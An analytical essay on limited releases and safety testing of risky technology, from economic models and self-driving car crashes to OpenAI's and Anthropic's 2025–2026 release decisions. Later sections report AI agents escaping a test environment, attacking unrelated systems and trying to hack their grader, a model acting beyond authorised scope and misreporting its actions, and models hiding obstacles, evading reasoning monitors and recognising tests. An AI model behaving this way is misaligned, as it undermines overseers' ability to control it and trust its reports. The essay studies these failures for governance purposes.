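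These figures assume that the developer recognises every case. If it hears about only one in three, it needs 90,000 users for the same 95% chance. Harms that look like ordinary misfortunes are much harder to find. Suppose one person in 100 becomes depressed in a given year anyway, and a chatbot causes one more case per 10,000 users. Among 30,000 users, the chatbot would cause three extra cases on top of about 300 others, a number that typically varies by about 17 through chance alone. The developer would need about four million users, too many for a limited release, before the extra cases were twice the usual random variation.

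### Why developers skip trials that society would want

In the May 2026 version of their model, Guerreiro and colleagues treat a limited release, which they call beta testing, as a way to buy information. In the first period, the developer releases its AI product to everyone or to a limited number of users. In the second, it uses what it has learned to decide whether to sell to everyone or withdraw. Harm to outsiders grows with the number of users, including during the trial. The chance that a trial with m users produces useful information is

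π = (m/κ)^α

for m up to κ, the number of users at which information is certain. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, determines how informative small trials are. If α is 0.5, a trial with a quarter of κ users has a 50% chance of producing information.

A developer in this model runs a trial only if it expects to lose money by releasing to everyone immediately. Suppose a product is worth 100 per user and has a 50% chance of causing 300 of harm per user. The expected harm is 150 per user, which is more than the product is worth, so running a trial first would be better for society. But a developer that bears a third of the harm expects to pay only 50 per user, so it releases the product to everyone without a trial.

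The trials that developers do run tend to be larger than society would want, because developers ignore part of the harm done during the trial and are more hopeful about the result. By the model's formula, though, the developer and society both choose exactly κ users if a small fraction of the population is enough for certain information and the product has a reasonable chance of success. For a product with millions of potential users, they are therefore likely to disagree mainly about whether to hold a trial at all.

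Making developers pay for all the damage wouldn't persuade an optimistic developer to hold a trial. In the example, a developer that puts the chance of harm at 20% would expect to pay only 60 per user, so it would still release to everyone.

A regulator could instead charge 150 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. This would prevent the immediate full release, but the optimistic developer also thinks the trial has an 80% chance of success, while society thinks 50%. If α is 0.5 and the trial is too small to be conclusive, the developer would make it about 2.6 times as large as society wants. The regulator could correct the charge if it knew the developer's beliefs, but developers would gain by pretending to be more worried than they are.

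Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a policy with two stages:

1. The regulator compares the expected harm with the expected benefit. It either approves full release or allows a trial with a stated maximum number of users.
2. After the trial, the regulator uses the results to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the product.

The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs. No developer in the model is more pessimistic than society, so each uses the whole trial it is allowed. The policy then produces the social optimum, even if developers can't pay for all the damage. Financial regulators already use similar trials, called regulatory sandboxes. The UK's financial regulator introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 others have followed.

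The word "optimum" is too strong, because the 2026 version of the model takes the product as given. In the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues also let developers choose how innovative to be, and found that testing combined with approval did not guarantee the best outcome. The first-stage decision also relies on the regulator's estimate of the risk. If that estimate is badly wrong, the regulator may approve a dangerous product without a trial.

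The policy also needs releases to be reversible. If the developer can't withdraw the product, the trial results come too late to help, and the regulator can only approve or forbid the release at the start.

### Waiting for evidence or going out to get it

A similar dispute concerns how fast society should adopt AI as a whole. Sam Altman of OpenAI, quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, believes the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn". *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for slow adoption.

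In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. People learn about the danger by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes one less likely, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology.

The numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen. If one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 40 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 3%. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors could not stop using it.

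If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years. In the model, no sector should adopt it for about the first 18 years, partly because it starts out no better than the old one. If the advantage is 1.8 points a year, the first sectors should switch after about 9 years, but full adoption takes almost 60. It takes longer because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay gives up little compared with a long future of faster growth.

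Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that waiting teaches people nothing if harms appear only in use. In Gans's two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of society that adopts it.

The table applies this model to a technology worth 100 that does 150 of damage if harmful, with both periods counting equally. "Time alone" means that people learn by the second period whether the technology is harmful, even if no one adopts it. The January 2024 draft misprints the formula for irreversible adoption, so the figures come directly from the model's welfare function.

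| How people learn | Is adoption reversible? | Best initial adoption at 60% risk | Best initial adoption at 70% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From adoption | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From adoption | No | 67% | 43% |
| From time alone | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From time alone | No | 0% | 0% |

At a 70% risk, the expected damage is 105, so a society that couldn't learn would not adopt the technology. If it can learn from adoption and reverse it, it should accept a small expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is safe. If it can learn from adoption but can't reverse it, it should still adopt partially. At a 60% risk, irreversibility makes a society that learns from adoption more cautious than one that can't learn. If time alone reveals whether the technology is safe and adoption is irreversible, society should wait at either level of risk,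 as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

Neither model allows for a small trial that reveals a lot. In Gans's model, releasing a product to 1% of people gives a 1% chance of discovering harm. But a trial of 30,000 people, only 0.3% of a population of ten million, has a 95% chance of revealing a harm that affects one user in 10,000. Gans's assumption fits harms that emerge only when most people use a technology, such as a change in how whole classes of students learn.

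The two sides are closer in their practical advice. Gans recommends small-scale experiments in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), written for general readers, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption in a few sectors might speed up learning. The most important factor is how many people must use a product before its harm becomes visible. A trial avoids most of the dispute if a small group is enough. When it takes most of the population, the choice between waiting and adopting depends largely on whether society can reverse the adoption.

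### Uber: more cars, fewer safeguards

Developers of self-driving cars have learned from driving on public roads for years. Uber's operation in Tempe, Arizona, had 40 test cars and 254 operators, according to the NTSB. Before one of its cars was in a fatal crash in March 2018, the cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

The way Uber ran its tests was a clearer sign of danger than the number of earlier incidents, because in 33 of those 37 incidents another vehicle had hit Uber's car. Operators routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, but the software did not account for them. In less than a year, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it rarely checked the videos from inside the cars.

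Uber nevertheless went from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies used two, including Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM). When Uber's system was driving, it also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system working. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

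Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor ordered its testing privileges suspended a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, with two operators in each car. In a simulation of the crash, its software from September 2018 braked in time. Uber could probably have found and fixed this fault before the crash if it had tested the software on jaywalkers in simulation or on a closed track.

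### Cruise: a crash and a lost permit

By 2023, Cruise was carrying passengers in San Francisco in driverless cars. In August, state regulators allowed it to charge for these rides throughout the city at all hours. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

On October 2, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

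The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It declared the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. It said the video Cruise first showed officials ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video.

After the crash, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise paid a federal penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. The crash was not the only reason GM stopped, but losing the permit and the regulator's trust cost far more than the fine.

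### Waymo: expansion in stages

Waymo has also tested on people who never agreed to take part, but it expanded as evidence came in. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, more than a third of them in the previous six months.

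Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 in the same areas. The human rate is one such crash per 4.8 million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would have given 95% confidence that Waymo's cars were at least as safe by this measure. Waymo could therefore get useful evidence about serious injuries while its service was still a small fraction of its present size.

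Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and that outsiders can check. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The distance the cars have driven is now close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, which assumes no deaths. But the published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the cars' death rate is at least as low as that of human drivers.

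Results also vary by city. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer crashes that caused any injury than human drivers in San Francisco, but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. A good record in one city is therefore imperfect evidence of how safe the cars will be in the next, which is a reason to expand city by city.

Waymo has had warning signs too. In December 2025, it announced a software recall after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. A software update costs far less than closing a programme. The main drawback of Waymo's approach has probably been slower growth.

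### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 (GZERO Media, *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*), but did not release it to the public. The company considered the model too dangerous to release because of a leap in its hacking abilities, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software.

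Glasswing only partly fits the trials in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, though they present it as an example. Anthropic had picked organisations that it expected to use its AI model well. Their experience could show what the AI model was capable of, but not how often criminals would misuse it or how much damage they would do. Glasswing seems more like a head start for defenders than a trial on a sample of future users.

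The government also influenced how many organisations got access. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access further. The blog post *The Mythos Boomerang* (2026) says the plan was to expand from roughly 50 organisations to roughly 120. The White House's request resembles the first stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' policy, in which the regulator limits the size of the trial, but there was no public rule for what evidence would allow a wider release.

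On June 9, nine weeks after the earlier announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the release announcement, describes a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Because both the users and the product had changed, even a perfect record among the Glasswing partners would have provided little evidence about whether these safeguards could withstand determined attackers.

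Outsiders still disagreed about the danger at that point. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

### When a limited release is a good way to learn

A limited release can test for a harm only if the developer can detect it during the trial. A car crash leaves sensor data and usually a report, but emotional dependence on a chatbot may develop over years without anyone telling the developer. Before the trial, the developer should decide which events to count, how long to watch for them and what result would make it stop the trial.

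The release also has to be reversible. A developer can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A limited release of a downloadable model becomes a full release as soon as one user publishes a copy. Even when a developer can withdraw its product, some of the harm may be permanent, as it was in Tempe.

The total harm in the trial has to be small, and limiting the number of users doesn't always ensure this. Suppose one user in 10,000 would use an AI model for an attack that harms a million people. A trial with 1,000 users would have a 9.5% chance of including such a user, and the expected number of victims would be 100,000. Developers should look for dangers of this kind in a secure laboratory rather than through a limited release.

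Finally, the people exposed should have agreed to the risk. Passengers can accept it when they order a driverless taxi, but pedestrians and other drivers can't opt out. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months before the Tempe crash, so the only people at risk besides its own operators were members of the public who hadn't agreed to it. A public authority can accept a risk on their behalf if it knows what the company is testing and can stop the trial. Arizona could stop Uber's tests but lacked the information to decide whether it should.

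## Judging real release decisions by AI companies

Outsiders can judge many release decisions from dates, published limits and what the company did after the tests, even though they rarely know what the company believed about a model's risk or how much a delay would have hurt it.

### Five checks for an outsider

| Check | Convincing evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company fix its safety bar before it saw the results? | A dated, published limit that a test can measure | A statement after the tests that the model met "our standards" |
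| Could any result have stopped the release? | A past release that the company cancelled over bad results | A promise to take safety seriously, next to a launch date already announced |
| Did testers have enough time and the final model? | The testers' own account of their trials, dates and version | A number of days |
| Did the findings change anything? | A repair with scores before and after, a narrower release or a cancellation | A list of safeguards that the company had planned anyway |
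| Could someone independent see the evidence? | A report by outside testers that the company can't veto | A summary by the company |

The most important question about a release decision is whether a test result could have stopped the release. If not, the tests can at best guide repairs. OpenAI did badly by this standard in May 2024, when it reportedly told its safety staff that GPT-4o's launch date was fixed.

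The checks cover how a company made its decision, so a company can pass them all and still release a dangerous model. Outsiders often can't find out whether a company passed a particular check. Some suspicion is reasonable if the company could easily have published the information, but it may have good security reasons not to, especially for tests of a model's hacking ability.

### OpenAI's tests and limits in 2025

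In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which was released later that month. GPT-4 was tested for about six months before its 2023 launch, and one tester said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

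That reply is fair for automated tests, since a computer can run in a day what once took weeks. It is less convincing for human testers looking for unexpected abilities. If they have the same chance of finding a given ability each day and take 60 days on average, they have a 95% chance of finding it within six months but only 11% within a week. Ten times as many testers, working independently, would raise the one-week figure to 69%. A company can therefore make up for much of the lost time by hiring more testers, so outsiders should ask how many people tested a model as well as for how long.

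Criddle also reported that OpenAI had run some tests on earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released. The company said they were basically identical. It may have been right, but outsiders had no way to compare them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 without a system card, the safety report that normally accompanies its models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. A model weaker than those already on sale probably adds little danger. But OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models, and therefore which ones require a report.

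The next day, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level requires. One clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

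The clause makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, refusing the same request prevents less harm. The clause makes much less sense for a model that exceeds its instructions, because each company's accidents add to the total harm. It also lets the least careful company influence everyone's safety standards, although OpenAI's promise to stay more protective limits how far it could lower its own. Outsiders can at least check whether OpenAI keeps its promise of a public announcement.

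The same revision removed persuasion from the abilities the framework tracks, and OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage rules and other policies. A year earlier, GPT-4o had reportedly exceeded the company's limit for persuasion, though the result was disputed. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, but when a company drops a limit after a disputed result, its later models can no longer be found to exceed it.

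OpenAI did better in July 2025 with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. A week before the planned release, Sam Altman postponed it, writing that the company needed time for more safety tests and didn't yet know how much. This was the second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). The model, gpt-oss, came out on August 5, about three weeks late. An accompanying paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025), describes how OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That was the right kind of test, because an attacker could do the same and OpenAI couldn't reverse the release. We don't know what result would have made OpenAI cancel it.

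### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a weaker commitment. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that the company would now consider a delay if it both led the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

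Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly. The company argued that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the change understandable but a bad sign, because it suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Painter also worried that without a clear limit, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would alarm people.

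Anthropic is right that one company can't remove the danger by stopping, but stopping may still reduce it. In Gan's race model, a single lab that slows down reduces risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would. The effect of a real pause depends on whether rivals respond by slowing down or speeding up, which nobody knows with any confidence.

The main loss for outsiders was that a pause became harder to predict. Under the old policy, they could compare Anthropic's safety measures with its models and say whether it had to stop. Under the new one, they would also need to know whether its leaders believe the company is ahead and how they rate the danger.

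Other companies also changed their promises. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A weaker promise doesn't prove that a company tests less, and some old promises may have been impractical. But if companies change their limits quietly, outsiders have to keep dated copies of every policy to check whether a company set a limit before seeing its test results.

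### GPT-6 Astra: a release above the highest threshold

OpenAI's decisions in autumn 2026 followed an incident in which its AI agents broke out of their test environment. The agents' main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of OpenAI's main rival, describes how the agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

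On August 7, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, it paused some further model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

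OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded to the findings by isolating its test systems more strictly, encrypting saved copies of the model, monitoring its agents' full activity, and requiring models to pass a new alignment test before employees may use them.

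It is less clear whether OpenAI decided beforehand which safeguards would be enough. The 2025 framework already included the Critical threshold but didn't specify the safeguards required at that level, and it required the company to halt further development until it had specified them. If OpenAI wrote those requirements only after Astra approached the threshold, it already knew the results when it chose the standard.

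Independent testers had early access to the model, but their results were largely inconclusive. Apollo Research, one of these testers, found that Astra often recognised evaluations. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour therefore gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI had launched Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". Six days later, it expanded its account of the limitations, adding a warning in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but customers who read the report at launch didn't have it.

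### What the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 to power ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On September 28, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back.

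Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Jain explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false account may never find out that the agent overstepped, and so may never correct it.

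The decision covered only one model in the generation. OpenAI sold a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives safety results for another, GPT-6.1 Terra.

OpenAI disclosed much less about the withheld model than it does about models it releases. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects academics' responses from the next day. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that OpenAI had not publicly defined "scope and authorisation". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said that the information released so far didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without the model's scores and the bar it had to meet, outsiders can't tell whether it narrowly missed or fell far short.

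### Scrapped or delayed?

News reports disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, reported a delay, while Gangwar and Kanchwala reported a cancellation, as did Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Jain's most quoted words, that the version "didn't quite meet the bar", are consistent with either account.

OpenAI's other statements point to a cancellation. Ray reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. The next Astra, released on November 17, was named GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI compared its safety results with those of GPT-6 Astra, treating that model as its predecessor. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, also compares its price with that of GPT-6 Astra, although he lists a 6.1 version of the smaller Sol.

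OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, but for customers the effect was close to a delay. They had expected a better Astra sometime in October, and they got one between two and a half and seven weeks later.

### How much credit the decision deserves

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at the company. It made that decision despite having a planned launch month, an improved product and rivals close behind.

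OpenAI gave up less by holding back the model than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had released two more models the week before, so it could still compete with its rivals. It had also just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and its announcement came one day before AI executives met President Trump to discuss safety. A company in that position would gain some goodwill from holding back a model, whatever it thought of the danger.

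Cancelling a model is weaker evidence that a company takes its safety tests seriously if a careless company would often cancel too. As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks it 50% likely that a company is serious. A serious company cancels a model with bad test results 80% of the time, and a careless one does so 20% of the time. After one cancellation, the outsider should be 80% confident that the company is serious. If cancelling is cheap and popular enough that a careless company would do it half the time, the outsider should be only 62% confident.

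We also don't know whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the scores. "No worse than the previous model" would be a simple rule to set in advance, and it fits Jain's comparison with the predecessor, but OpenAI could equally have decided that the scores were too low after seeing them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but objects that a private company shouldn't be making this decision at all. The objection seems right even if you trust OpenAI's present managers, since nothing would have stopped them from deciding the other way.

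### What GPT-6.2 Astra's results showed

The November results let outsiders check whether OpenAI had fixed the two problems. The evidence on unauthorised behaviour is fairly good. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests.

In two tests of honest reporting, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Businesses that use the models through other software presumably have to add such instructions themselves.

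OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions, but released GPT-6.2 Astra, which also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of reporting. There may be good reasons for this, since failing to mention a missing file is less serious than lying about an unauthorised action, and GPT-6.1 Astra had failed on scope as well. But without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or a lower one.

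Other findings did lead to changes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, that both models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. In response, OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse, which partly solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and Mowshowitz sees no sign of a plan to fix that.

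Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test. The arithmetic supports this if models behave better when they suspect a test. Suppose the old model suspected a test in half of its runs, and misbehaved in 1% of those and 4% of the rest. Its measured rate would be 2.5%. If the new model has the same measured rate but suspects a test in 80% of runs, and still misbehaves in 1% of those, it must misbehave in 8.5% of the rest. These numbers are made up, and a model may mention tests more often without behaving differently. Still, companies should publish separate scores for runs with and without signs of suspicion, which would make the comparison much more informative.

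### Anthropic's delay of November 30

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed work on its next model. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes this as both a paused release and delayed training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes it only as delayed training.

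Anthropic postponed "the pretraining of our next model" from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, according to a statement by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so Anthropic had no finished model to hold back. The later start will probably mean a later release, but Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's current models stay on sale.

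Anthropic's reason also differed from OpenAI's. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Because no test result caused the delay, we can learn little from it about how Anthropic would respond to a bad result. The delay does help against theft and damage during development, which tests before release come too late to prevent.

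Six weeks is a significant delay if Amodei is right that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is almost half of a three-month lead. Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Moving people is better evidence than an announcement, because it slows development and outsiders can later ask what those people produced.

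The weak point of Anthropic's delay is the standard for ending it. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models would require a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time, but the passage announcing the delay doesn't define that standard in measurable terms. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Unless its outside evaluators report on whether the standard has been met, Anthropic alone will judge that.

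Dropping its promise in February evidently didn't mean that Anthropic would never pause. Nine months after arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense, it slowed down unilaterally. But the company was under pressure by then. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut and amid growing calls for new restrictions on AI. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company.

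### Why the rise in Anthropic's shares proves little

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One price move can't establish that investors reward caution. If they do, the reward could offset some of the money that a company loses by delaying in the race models.

The shares had been trading for only 11 days, and the price was still swinging widely. They had gained 17% on their first day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the typical daily swing (one standard deviation) was 5%, the price would move 7% or more in either direction on about one day in six, even without any news.

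Investors could also have been reacting to other news, or to the market as a whole. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, and Amodei's essay proposed a law that would bind Anthropic's competitors too. Even if investors did like the delay, they may have been pleased that it was only six weeks. Better evidence would come from many such announcements by several companies, after subtracting the movement of similar shares on the same days.

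### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of the open questions about these decisions concern evidence that only the company has. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company, can examine that evidence directly. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of the company's models. The assessment covers training as well as finished models, so the evaluators can look for problems well before a release.

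Anthropic announced the details in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Roughly what an employee may see | What falls within each evaluator's agreed scope |
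| What they may publish | Their own reports, without a company veto | Their own reports |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Both companies keep the release decision for themselves, so an evaluator who finds something alarming can report it but can't stop a launch.

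The wider access matters because a company that sets the scope can leave out the part where the problem is. An evaluator with an employee's access can also learn which tests the company considered but never ran, which would not appear in any published report. A narrower scope still has some advantages. Four organisations with different methods may notice more than one organisation would, and a company can protect its secrets more easily if each sees only part of its work.

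Redactions and delays matter most just before a release. If OpenAI asks an evaluator to wait two months, the report may describe a model that customers have already replaced. A redaction could remove the only score that would let readers check the company's claim. Evaluators could limit both problems by always disclosing when they have removed something and what kind of information it was, and by publishing at least a short verdict on release day.

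Embedded evaluators could have cleared up much of the uncertainty about GPT-6.1 Astra by confirming when OpenAI set its bar and how far the model fell below it. They could do the same for Anthropic in January. Barez warns, however, that companies could capture an evaluation system for their own benefit. An evaluator that depends on a company's continued invitation has a reason to soften its criticism. The arrangement will be more credible once evaluators have published something their host disliked and kept their access.

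### Signs of too little testing

Some warning signs are visible even without inside access:

- **The company reports no failures but not the number of trials.** If failures are independent, 200 clean runs are still consistent with a true failure rate of 1.5%. That would mean 15,000 failures in a million uses.
- **Outsiders quickly find serious faults.** Every model has some. But if users find a common and dangerous one within days of the launch, the company either missed it or knew about it.
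- **A limit changes as a model approaches it.** A good reason for the change would usually have been just as good six months earlier.
- **The tested version isn't the one on sale.** Small differences may be harmless, but the company should list them and repeat at least the most important tests.
- **Testers complain about time.** Their complaint deserves more weight if they can name a test that they had to leave out.

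None of these signs proves much alone. For example, a company with many frank testers may produce more complaints than a careless one whose staff are afraid to speak.

### Signs that testing only delays

More testing can also be wasteful, and outsiders who praise every delay give companies a reason to announce pointless delays. A test adds nothing but delay when no result would change the decision or lead to a repair. For example, a developer that sees no failures in 30,000 tasks can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Another 30,000 tasks without a failure would raise that confidence to 99.8%. The second round is worth running if the company requires 99% confidence, but it only delays the release if the company requires 95% and nothing else has changed.

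It is also a bad sign when a company repeats a kind of test that its model can recognise, because the company needs a different test. Another bad sign is when a finished model spends most of the delay waiting for someone to have time to examine it, which means the company needs more staff.

A useful pause should have a stated purpose and a condition for ending it. When Anthropic starts pretraining its next model, outsiders can ask which security and alignment measures the company has added since November, and whether METR's staff have checked them. If the company can't name any, the pause did little except delay training.
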